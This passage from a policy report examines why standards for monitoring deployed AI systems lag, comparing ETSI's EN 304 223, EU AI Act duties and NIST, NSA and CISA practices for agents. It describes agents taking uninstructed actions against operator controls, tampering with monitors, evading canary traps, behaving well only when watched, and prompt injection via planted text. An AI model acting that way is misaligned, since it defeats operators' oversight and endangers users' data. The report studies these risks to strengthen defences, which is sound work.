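The agency's example for the first item is an agent that is not allowed to delete emails, audit logs or datasets. An operator could turn this into a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first attempted deletion, without needing a statistical threshold. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants agents to produce reasoning logs that people can audit, so that staff can observe an agent and intervene.

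In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a request for information on agents in January 2026. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and on 16 October it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a NIST task group on monitoring and containing agents commented on the text. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

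The October practices came five months after the six agencies' guidance and go into more depth on incidents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary of the practices by two lawyers in National Law Review, wrongly describes them as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they can also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

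The three agencies recommend monitoring four layers: the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the machine it runs on and the network. Each layer can reveal different things. For instance, an agent's written reasoning may mention only tidying some files while the network records show it contacting an unknown server. The agencies also recommend "canaries", which are traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. One example is a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it is suspicious. Because an agent may try to interfere with its monitors, the agencies advise operators to keep the monitors and logs out of its reach and to test them by attacking them.

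Two of the practices come closer to a testable requirement than anything in ETSI's guide. The first is to keep time-stamped, tamper-protected logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it called and how it reasoned. An assessor can test this by giving an investigator the log of a known task and asking what happened. The logging practice also specifies a result and leaves the method open, as preferred in the ISO/IEC drafting rules. The second is to confirm, before restarting agents after an incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the agent's steps. This gives a clear pass or fail, but only for an incident that has already happened.

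The agencies also go further on speed, recommending real-time monitors, automatic shutdown of affected runs and a pause for similar agents. According to MeriTalk, participants at the May workshop had warned that automated attacks and agent failures could develop faster than people can react. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so an alert that someone reads days later would be little use.

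But the October practices address a different problem from ETSI's. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If an attacker causes the same actions through prompt injection, the agencies treat them as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. An operator who sees an agent sending customer files to a stranger won't know at first whether prompt injection caused it. The same monitoring could detect both cases, but the operator would need the text the agent had read to tell them apart.

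### The most specific and the vaguest instructions

The Digital Transformation Agency gives the most specific instruction on what to measure, recommending "setting alerts for high CPU usage, token use, or latency issues". CPU usage is the share of a computer's processor capacity in use, tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, and latency is the delay before it responds. An engineer could set up these three alerts in an afternoon. They would help catch an agent stuck in a loop, or one that an attacker has told to read an entire archive.

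The operator still has to decide what "high" means. For an agent that normally uses 4,000 tokens per task, an alert at 8,000 and an alert at 400,000 would both fit the wording, but the second might never go off. These alerts would also miss an attack that requires little work. An injected instruction to forward one confidential e-mail takes hardly any tokens, and the agent may carry it out as quickly as any other task.

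ETSI's recommendation on internal states is the vaguest. ETSI's guide quotes the recommendation that operators and developers should monitor these states "where they feel this could better enable them to address security threats". Because this condition depends on what an organisation feels, an assessor could hardly ever show that the organisation had failed to meet the recommendation. In ETSI's chatbot example, the operator takes no action on this recommendation because another company runs the model and the operator considers its existing logs sufficient.

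ETSI's examples give some ideas to an organisation that runs its own model. In one, a fraud-detection company tracks how much weight its model gives to each type of information. If the importance of a payment's location suddenly falls, criminals may have changed their tactics or tampered with the system. But the meaning of "internal states" is unclear. ETSI first illustrates the term with hidden layers and attention weights, which are parts of a model's internal calculations, but its advice on storing internal-state data also covers records of users' sessions and conversations. An operator could therefore encrypt its chat records and believe it had dealt with internal states without ever looking inside the model.

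### The answers compared

The table compares Principle 12, ETSI's four examples and the October 2026 practices for agents. Quoted words come from the documents or, for the October practices, from the National Law Review's summary. A blank cell means the principle or example does not cover that point.

| Text | What to log | What to detect | At what threshold | How fast | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
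| EN 304 223, Principle 12 | Actions of the system and its users | Anomalies, security breaches, unexpected behaviour | | | |
| ETSI guide: chatbot | Timestamps, session identifiers, response times | Failed queries, more conversations passed to staff | "a threshold" | "Regularly" | Operators, after an alert |
| ETSI guide: fraud detection | Access attempts, predictions, flagged transactions | Surges in flagged transactions, falling accuracy, drift | "unusually high number" | "regular log analysis" | Operators, after an alert |
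| ETSI guide: language model sold as a service | Fine-tuning, deployments, usage data | Jailbreaking, misuse, poisoning, changes in language | "sudden spikes" | "periodic log reviews" | Operators, after an alert |
| ETSI guide: openly released model | Feedback, contributors, rounds of training | Bias, toxic outputs, poisoning | "significant deviations" | | |
| October 2026 practices for agents | Agents' steps, tool calls, reasoning, rejected actions | Uninstructed actions that compromise controls | "significant uninstructed actions" | Real-time monitoring, automatic shutdown | Automatic systems first; leadership approves a restart |

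## What does the law require after deployment, and are the standards behind it ready?

EN 304 223 and the agencies' guidance on monitoring AI systems are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU's AI Act does require monitoring, and regulators will be able to fine organisations that neglect it. But the Act's wording is general because EU product laws leave technical detail to harmonised standards. Most of the standards for the AI Act are unfinished.

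The European Ombudsman traces this arrangement to 1985, when the EU's "New Approach" limited product legislation to essential requirements. For example, a law can require that small children cannot choke on a toy's loose parts, and a standard then describes a test cylinder that no loose part may fit into.

If the standard is missing, the duty still applies, but there is no agreed way to measure compliance. A company has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of cyber security is and defend that decision to a regulator. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, and it is up to the authorities to prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

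### Which systems the duties cover

Most of the Act's duties after deployment concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. A bank's customer chatbot normally isn't on the list, and the entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. Two of the four organisations in ETSI's implementation guide would therefore probably have none of the monitoring duties below, although general cyber security and data protection laws would still apply to them.

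The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and the company that sells it is the provider. The Act's term "operator" is broader than ETSI's because it includes importers and distributors.

### Logs

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Detecting attacks is not a separate purpose, though an attack that endangers people would come under the first.

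The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a credit-scoring system has to work out for itself which events to log.

This leaves room for disagreement. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply, because many failures arise from how people and the system share the work. For instance, a log may show that an employee approved a credit refusal, but not whether the employee reviewed it first. A provider could reply that Article 12 does not mention such records.

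Two standards are meant to settle questions like this. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities for AI systems, and a European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, adds requirements tailored to the Act. Under the European draft, if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. An assessor could test this in much the same way as the reconstruction test in the October 2026 practices for agents.

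But the draft may not cover every attack. Although its examples of events include changes in security status, it counts a threat to the system as a hazard only if the threat is itself a source of harm, meaning injury to people or interference with their fundamental rights. If a competitor copied the credit-scoring model by querying it, the provider would lose money, but applicants might not be harmed. The provider could then argue that it doesn't have to log the events that would reveal the copying.

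Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. ETSI suggests a year for a chatbot, twice that minimum. Neither article requires anyone to read the logs during the retention period. Deployers may also struggle to prove that they comply. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

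### Detecting and responding to attacks

*Article 15* is the Act's clearest basis for security monitoring. It requires providers to design high-risk systems for an appropriate level of cyber security throughout their lifecycle. Their technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of threat, including data poisoning and model flaws.

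The paragraph is about resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which is another reason to doubt that it covers agents acting without an attacker. The Act is also stricter about accuracy than about security, since providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use but not the share of attacks it detects. A bank choosing between two credit-scoring products could compare their error rates but not their attack detection rates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

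The draft cyber security standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, follows Article 15 closely. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five threats. It also has a short clause on generative AI and a chapter on testing, with life-cycle triggers and acceptance criteria. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, which existing guidance on monitoring mostly lacks. But the five detection clauses are brief, at roughly a page or less each.

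Providers may also use alternatives to measures they cannot reasonably attain, if they justify the alternatives in the technical documentation. This is sensible while detection methods are immature, but two providers could meet the same standard with very different levels of protection. The draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards, so a provider would also need those to deal with a stolen administrator's password.

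### Monitoring by deployers and providers

Under *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". This is firmer than EN 304 223, which only recommends that operators analyse their logs, but the quality of the monitoring depends on the provider's instructions. If the instructions require the bank to compare approval rates every month but don't mention attacks, the bank can follow them fully without looking for attacks. Financial institutions can also meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

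If a deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use.

Providers have the broader duty under *Article 72*, which requires them to set up a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects, documents and analyses data on how their high-risk systems perform. The monitoring must check that the systems continue to meet the Act's requirements, including Article 15, so providers have to consider cyber security as well as accuracy. Where relevant, they must also analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems.

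Article 72 does not specify how often providers should analyse the data or what result should prompt action. Providers may also have trouble getting the data. A provider whose product runs on the bank's own servers depends largely on what the bank passes on, and deployers need only inform providers "where relevant".

A common template for monitoring plans was supposed to supply some of the missing detail. The original text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, required the Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template and a list of the elements each plan must include. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The template is therefore due 19 months later than originally planned, in a weaker legal form, and only three months before the first providers need a plan.

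### The state of the standards

The table shows how far each supporting standard had progressed by late 2026.

| Article | Main duty after deployment | Supporting standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System records events automatically | prEN 18229-1, which draws on ISO/IEC 24970 | European draft in development, publication forecast for May 2027 |
| 15 | Measures to detect and respond to attacks, where appropriate | prEN 18282 | Draft in development, publication forecast for January 2027 |
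| 19 | Provider keeps logs for at least six months | Retention clauses in prEN 18229-1 | As for Article 12 |
| 26 | Deployer monitors the system and keeps logs | No dedicated standard requested | |
| 72 | Provider runs a monitoring system and plan | Quality management standard (prEN 18286 in draft) | Published October 2026 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that only one of the requested standards, the one on quality management, had been published. The briefing does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, so the standard probably gives no presumption of conformity yet.

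ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, is further along than its European counterpart. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft, and ISO later listed it as under publication.

The forecasts for the two European drafts may be optimistic. Both drafts entered public enquiry, when national members comment, in May 2026. By then, the cyber security draft was eight months behind CEN's schedule and the logging draft was fifteen months behind. The quality management standard took about a year from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, both drafts would be published around May 2027, which matches the forecast for the logging draft but is four months later than the forecast for the cyber security draft.

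To save time, the committees may skip the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. CEN-CENELEC calls this an exceptional and temporary measure in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and says comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. The first edition could therefore include a detection clause even if a national body had said it was too vague to test. The public can't easily follow this process. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made.

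Even after the standards are finished, following them may not create a presumption that the Act's monitoring duties have been met. Under Article 40, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. That section includes Articles 12 and 15, but not Articles 19, 26 and 72. On this wording, a provider could gain a presumption that its system can log events and resist attacks, but not that anyone monitors it properly. The quality management standard could still help a provider organise its monitoring and show a regulator that it had done so.

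### Why EN 304 223 does not fill the gap

ETSI's EN 304 223 is already available, and a provider can use it as evidence of good practice, but it gives no presumption of conformity. It is a European Standard because of how it was approved, which does not make it "harmonised", a term that refers to a standard's role in EU law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for high-risk systems.

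Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead, which give the same presumption of conformity, if the requested standards are late and it does not expect to cite any within a reasonable period. The first condition seems to be met, because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The second is harder to satisfy while CEN forecasts publication in 2027.

### Two readings of the delay

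The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as a bank's credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as a hospital's diagnostic device, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Commission presented the delay as time to finish the supporting documents. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said when she proposed the delay that standards and guidelines should be in place before the duties apply, and denied that the EU was backing down. Another problem is that member states are still setting up the authorities that will supervise the market, according to Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements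 for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

A later deadline could also give everyone less reason to hurry. A member of the committee writing the standards describes early signs of this in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* (roughly, "The delay to the AI regulation is a gift. Don't waste it"). Compliance teams were putting away their plans, and people were asking whether to cancel training. The writer still supports using the extra time, and argues that the standards will make compliance clearer but not easier, so organisations that keep preparing will be on the right course.

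The record so far gives some support to both readings. The committees missed two deadlines as the original dates approached, so pressure alone was not enough to produce the standards, but it probably prompted the decision to let them skip a vote. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* notes that the final law sets fixed dates, which limits the risk of further delay. If the cyber security standard is late again, providers will have to comply in December 2027 without it. Publication in May 2027 would leave about seven months for the Commission to review and cite the text, and providers would have to adapt their systems in whatever time remained.

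### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these rules by October 2026. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

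In the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to monitoring how their models behave and are used after release, so that they can tell whether the risks are still acceptable. The suggested methods include user feedback, channels for reporting incidents, rewards for people who find flaws, and log analysis that protects privacy. Signatories also give independent evaluators access to their models to support this monitoring.

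Signatories define which attackers they intend to withstand, including outsiders and their own staff, and choose security measures to match. Much of this concerns the theft of model weights. The code's recommended measures include intrusion detection and a team to respond to alerts, but it sets no minimum detection rate. The code applies to the company that provides the model, so a bank that builds a chatbot on that model has made no commitment under it to monitor anything.

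The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first steps have been requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

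An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in the same newsletter, calls on the Commission to use its full range of powers to follow up these requests. The signatories point out that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify them. Verification is particularly important for monitoring, because the provider usually holds the logs needed to judge how well it was done.

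### The UK's voluntary approach

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act and relies on a detailed but voluntary code of practice. The EU has legal duties but lacks most of the detailed standards to support them.

The UK approach lets the government revise its advice quickly as attacks change, and organisations could start using the code at once instead of waiting for a committee. But if a British bank logs its chatbot's activity and never reads the logs, the code gives no regulator the power to make it do so. A British company that sells a high-risk system in the EU will still have to comply with the AI Act. The British standards body is also a member of CEN, whose members must adopt European Standards as national ones. If prEN 18282 is approved, it will therefore become a British Standard that UK companies can choose to follow.

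## Why have standards for deployment and monitoring lagged?

The broadest evidence on why guidance about monitoring is so thin comes from a March 2026 NIST study, in which Rao and colleagues collected the difficulties that practitioners and researchers had met in monitoring AI systems. The UK government's account of how it drafted its code adds some detail about one standard. Together, the two sources suggest six explanations.

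### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, another for 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, held with NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues thank people from more than ten agencies and about 200 outside experts. (They also give a total of over 250 participants, although the three attendance figures add up to 216.)

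At the same time, the team reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers. It followed up their references, took suggestions from workshop attendees and ended with 87 papers, none released after June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by type of monitoring and type of difficulty, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the same way.

One of the main findings is that monitoring methods and tools lack trusted guidelines or standards. One attendee complained that there was no standard for judging an organisation's monitoring. Another wanted a common layer for security monitoring that would work across providers' systems. Others didn't know what to measure, or what to do after finding an anomaly. Several of the papers describe the same problem, though Rao and colleagues add that research outside AI may already contain useful methods that people working on AI overlook.

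The study reports opinions but not how many attendees shared each one. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and chat logs. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers, twice as many as described themselves as deployers or distributors of AI systems. Attendees could choose more than one role. The organisers also asked what made monitoring difficult, which is a different question from why committees had written so little about it.

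The study covers security in even less detail. It lists only one barrier specific to security monitoring, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, such as a model behaving well only when it has worked out that someone is watching. The list omits attacks such as strangers planting instructions in the e-mails of a bank's customers. It is short partly because Rao and colleagues classify problems with reporting incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities as common to all monitoring.

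A short list of open problems doesn't mean that security monitoring is in good shape, either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an area with few problems listed in their survey may be one that researchers don't yet understand well enough to describe. They left monitoring out of the survey to keep its scope manageable.

An explanation of the lag has to rest on a difference between the stages before and after release. The difficulty of monitoring is not enough, because designing a secure AI system is hard too, and EN 304 223 still has 57 provisions on design and development.

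### Security by design

Software engineers have long taught that faults are cheapest to fix early. If a bank's architect notices on a diagram that a planned chatbot can read every customer's records, she only has to change the diagram. Fixing the same flaw after launch requires new code, new tests, an interruption to service and perhaps letters to customers. People who have learned this will tend to start a security standard with design and put most of their effort there.

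DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), which reports on the consultation on the UK code, places the code within a "secure by design" approach, which makes developers responsible for building security into their technology. DSIT had already applied this approach to internet-connected devices and app stores. EN 304 223 is based on the UK code, so it inherited the emphasis on development. Rao and colleagues describe a related habit in software engineering called "shifting left", which means moving quality checks earlier in development.

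But software engineers also learned to monitor their systems in use. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, the industry was settling on DevOps, a way of working that combines development with operations, and a version for machine learning came later. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that monitoring is not new in cyber security. A committee that borrowed its design rules from software security could have borrowed monitoring rules from it too. The NCSC and CISA did something like this in 2023, when they devoted nine of the 17 headings in their guidelines to the stages after release.

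The lesson about early fixes may also apply poorly to AI. A designer can limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting what the chatbot is allowed to do, but can't remove the weakness at the design stage, because the chatbot's job requires it to read text written by strangers. Operators therefore need to detect more problems after deployment. The design-first habit probably influenced EN 304 223, but it was a poor basis for deciding where the effort should go.

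### Dependence on the use

What counts as suspicious depends on what a system is for. A system that reads X-rays should never receive a written instruction, so a single one justifies an alarm, but written instructions are a chatbot's normal input. A committee writing a standard for both needs requirements that fit both, and the easiest way to write them is to keep them vague.

Rao and colleagues found this difficulty in the workshops and the literature. One attendee said that each use had its own way of calculating metrics, which prevented the organisation from building shared monitoring tools. Clio's developers at Anthropic caution that the patterns the tool finds may not apply to AI systems with other capabilities and users.

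DSIT's drafting choices fit this explanation. It removed specific time periods from the principle on staff awareness to keep the provisions from being too prescriptive. When asked for more detail, it put the detail in the implementation guide rather than adding sub-provisions. One reason it gave was that a majority of respondents had found the draft detailed enough, but only 45% of the 107 who answered said so, while 32% disagreed and 23% didn't know. Even among those who were satisfied, the most common comment was that the code needed more detail or guidance.

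Design also depends on the use, however, and ETSI still sets requirements for it. Rather than list the permissions that an AI system may have, ETSI requires organisations to grant only those the system needs to function, and to assess the risks. A matching provision on monitoring would require each operator to choose its own alarm thresholds, write down the reasons and review them periodically. Although uses vary too much for ETSI to set one threshold for everybody, that doesn't explain why it never asks operators to set their own.

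Variation between deployments is also a weaker explanation for the lag in security standards than for the lag in accuracy standards. What counts as a good answer differs greatly between a bank's chatbot and a hospital's, but an instruction hidden in a web page works on both in much the same way. The attendee who wanted a common layer across providers was talking about security, where common rules are easier to imagine.

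### Immature measurement

The ISO/IEC drafting rules let a committee include only requirements that somebody can verify. To write a verifiable requirement on detection, the committee would need a baseline of the system's readings in normal use, a threshold for how far a reading may depart from that baseline before someone has to act, and a reliable record of what actually happened (ground truth) to check the alarms against.

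Rao and colleagues report that attendees asked whether anyone had established baselines, and saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. In a paper from the literature review, Dolin and colleagues say that ground truth often arrives late, costs a lot or never arrives. In another paper, Morales and colleagues warn that the lack of standard metrics can give organisations a misleading picture of performance.

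The complaints about baselines, thresholds and ground truth appear under functionality, not security, so extending them to security is an inference, though a reasonable one. Ground truth is probably scarcer in security, because attackers try to hide what they do. A customer will complain the same day if the bank wrongly blocks a card payment, but may never find out that a chatbot has passed their records to a stranger. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, points out that public reports cover only a fraction of real attacks.

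Immature methods directly shortened the UK code in one case, although that case concerned testing. The draft had four provisions on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents thought the provisions were too prescriptive, particularly as there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, and DSIT cut them to two.

DSIT dropped the detail on testing but kept the requirement. Under EN 304 223, operators still "shall" test a system before they deploy it, even though ETSI doesn't tell them how. The standard could have required log analysis in the same way, since an assessor can easily find out whether an operator has analysed its logs at all. Immature measurement therefore explains why Principle 12 has no numbers, but not why analysing the logs is only a recommendation.

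### Scattered knowledge

Before release, a developer can examine a model, its training data and its test results together. Once the model is in use, several companies may each hold part of the evidence of an attack, so a company required to detect attacks may not be able to do so alone.

Bommasani and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, observe that developers often don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and tells them. Companies may not be free to share what they know, because activity logs can contain personal data or be covered by privacy promises to business customers. Rao and colleagues also describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. A bank that rents a poisoned model from another company is in much the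 same position as the team without data.

Scattered knowledge makes attacks harder to detect, but it is also a reason to have a standard, and if anything it should have led to more provisions on monitoring. A bank can't decide on its own what its suppliers will tell it, but a committee can write duties for both sides. ETSI did this for known threats by requiring developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell their users. ETSI also wrote six provisions on supply chains, where knowledge is scattered well before release. Operators can also do some monitoring without anyone's help. A bank, for example, can record and read its own chatbot's conversations.

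### The pace of consensus

Standards take time because many organisations have to agree on them. The table traces EN 304 223 from the guidelines on which the UK government based its code to the deadline for national adoption.

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NCSC, CISA and partners publish their guidelines | |
| 15 May 2024 | UK government opens its consultation on a draft code | 6 months |
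| 31 January 2025 | UK government publishes the code | 8½ months |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the Technical Specification | 2 to 3 months |
| 8 September 2025 | Approval procedure for the European Standard begins | About 5 months |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts the European Standard | 3 months |
| 30 September 2026 | National bodies must have adopted it | Nearly 10 months |

The European Standard arrived 25 months after the guidelines, and the deadline for national adoption was nearly ten months after that. More than half of the 25 months had passed by the time DSIT published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). In a press release the same day, DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the code to ETSI's committee on securing AI. DSIT had chosen ETSI partly because its process is "usually fast", and the committee published the specification within three months. The slowest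 stage before adoption was the British government's consultation and redrafting.

Model developers moved faster than any of them. Early in their literature review, Rao and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest categories of monitoring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released these models between February and April 2025, after the UK code came out and no later than the month ETSI published its specification. All three companies had released successors by the time ETSI adopted the European Standard in December. Attendees at the NIST workshops said this causes trouble for operators, who have to adapt to each release and check that they can monitor its new features before using them.

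But slow consensus can't explain why 57 of the 72 provisions deal with design and development and only four with monitoring a running system, because all 72 went through the same steps on the same dates. Much of what an operator has to record also stays the same when the model changes. The bank, for example, logs a customer's message in the same way whichever version of the model answers it. The standards bodies for the EU's AI Act have been even slower to reach consensus and missed two deadlines, but their late draft on cyber security covers prevention as well as detection.

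Seeking agreement may have affected the wording of the monitoring provisions more than their timing. DSIT amended the draft provision on logging because the phrase "inputs and outputs" had confused some respondents. EN 304 223 refers to "system and user actions", which lets an operator leave the messages themselves out of its logs. DSIT also reported that, after feedback, it had changed the provision on continuously monitoring infrastructure from a "should" to a "shall", but the corresponding provision in ETSI's text is a "should". Either ETSI's members weakened it or DSIT described its own change wrongly, and ETSI does not explain the difference in the standard.

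### Cost and unwelcome findings

A bank that deploys a chatbot pays for much of its secure design once, but it has to keep paying for monitoring as long as the chatbot runs, because somebody has to store the logs, run the detection software and read the alerts. Monitoring that works may also reveal problems that the bank then has to disclose to its customers or a regulator.

One attendee at the NIST workshops said that nobody would pay for monitoring as an extra feature without buy-in from customers. Others mentioned the lack of incentives to report incidents and some organisations' interest in keeping embarrassing information to themselves. Monitoring costs more when agents work on long tasks and when a person has to check the results. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker model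 or higher running costs, to keep their agents open to monitoring. Expertise also costs money, and Musser and colleagues note that cyber security teams may lack the knowledge to recognise attacks on AI.

The British consultation gives some indication of whether these interests shaped the text. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few supplied figures. Some respondents called the monitoring principle too burdensome, but DSIT recorded the same complaint about three of the principles on design and development. Of those who answered, 87% supported including the monitoring principle, compared with a range of 83% to 90% across all twelve principles.

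This is evidence against open resistance, but it doesn't rule out less visible resistance. An organisation can support a principle on monitoring and still prefer its provisions to say "should". DSIT favoured ETSI partly because industry has a key role there, so companies that would pay to meet a requirement also help to write it.

Some commercial interests also favor stricter standards. According to Rao and colleagues, the market for AI monitoring tools is growing quickly, and sellers of those tools would benefit from stricter rules. Gekker and colleagues, who call for more AI security standards, disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits. They also disclose that another co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. More importantly, weak incentives to monitor are a common reason for having rules. They help explain why operators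 don't monitor their systems voluntarily, but they are a much weaker explanation for why a standards committee wouldn't ask them to.

### Would a standard be premature?

A defender of the committees could accept most of this and still argue that they were right to hold back. Once a committee publishes a method, buyers write it into contracts, suppliers build products around it and assessors learn to check for it. If the method turns out to be poor, organisations keep paying for it until the next revision, and those that have found a better one have to run both.

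A standard written too early can require a defence that attackers soon evade. If a committee had decided in 2023 that every chatbot must filter suspicious phrases such as "ignore your instructions", attackers would have reworded their messages or written them in Welsh. A bank using the filter would have kept its certificate and might have believed it was safer than it was.

The history of AI standards offers some support for this view. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most standards for managing AI risks predate the rise of general-purpose models and mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. They also see no stable scientific consensus about the newer models, because the technology changes so quickly. Manheim and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, doubt that standards written today will be sufficient in a year.

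Attendees at the NIST workshops raised a related problem, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it for control. For example, if an assessor scores an operator on how quickly it handles alerts, the operator could improve its score by setting the system to raise fewer alerts.

These are good reasons not to prescribe a detection method yet, but much weaker reasons to leave out logging and reporting. An operator can record what a user typed, what the model answered and which tools it called without knowing how to recognise an attack. If researchers describe a new attack next year, an operator that has kept its logs can search them for signs of it. Researchers also need records of real attacks to develop better detection, and these would supply some of the missing ground truth. Committees that wait for proven methods before requiring good records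 may therefore delay the development of those methods.

ETSI requires logging but only recommends analysis, which is consistent with this reasoning. But it doesn't specify what a log should contain or how long operators should keep it, and uncertainty about detection doesn't justify those omissions.

Reporting needs more preparation. Attendees didn't know whether to report odd behaviour by a model through the same channels as an ordinary security flaw. Databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. A committee could settle much of this by agreeing on definitions and contact points, without waiting for experimental results.

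A premature standard for logging could still do harm, though its mistakes would be easier to correct than a bad detection method. A standard that required operators to keep everything would create large stores of private conversations that could attract thieves. Removing names would not fully solve this, because timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify a user, as Chan and colleagues warn in another paper from the review. A log format agreed for chatbots in 2023 might also have had no field for an agent's tool calls. But a committee can add a field or shorten a retention period, and most operators could comply by changing a setting.

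Gekker and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of change. They want security requirements in place before vulnerable systems spread, with regular reviews and instructions for dealing with threats the requirements don't yet cover. They also warn against rigid checklists, which go out of date as attacks change. Their position is compatible with starting on logs and reports now, but they would also include verifiable figures for detection, which depend on measurements that are still immature.

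### Which explanations hold for security?

The design-first habit has the most direct support. The evidence for it comes from a government cyber security programme, and the habit would lead drafters to write more about design than about monitoring. This evidence is still circumstantial, because DSIT does not say that it kept the monitoring principle short for this reason.

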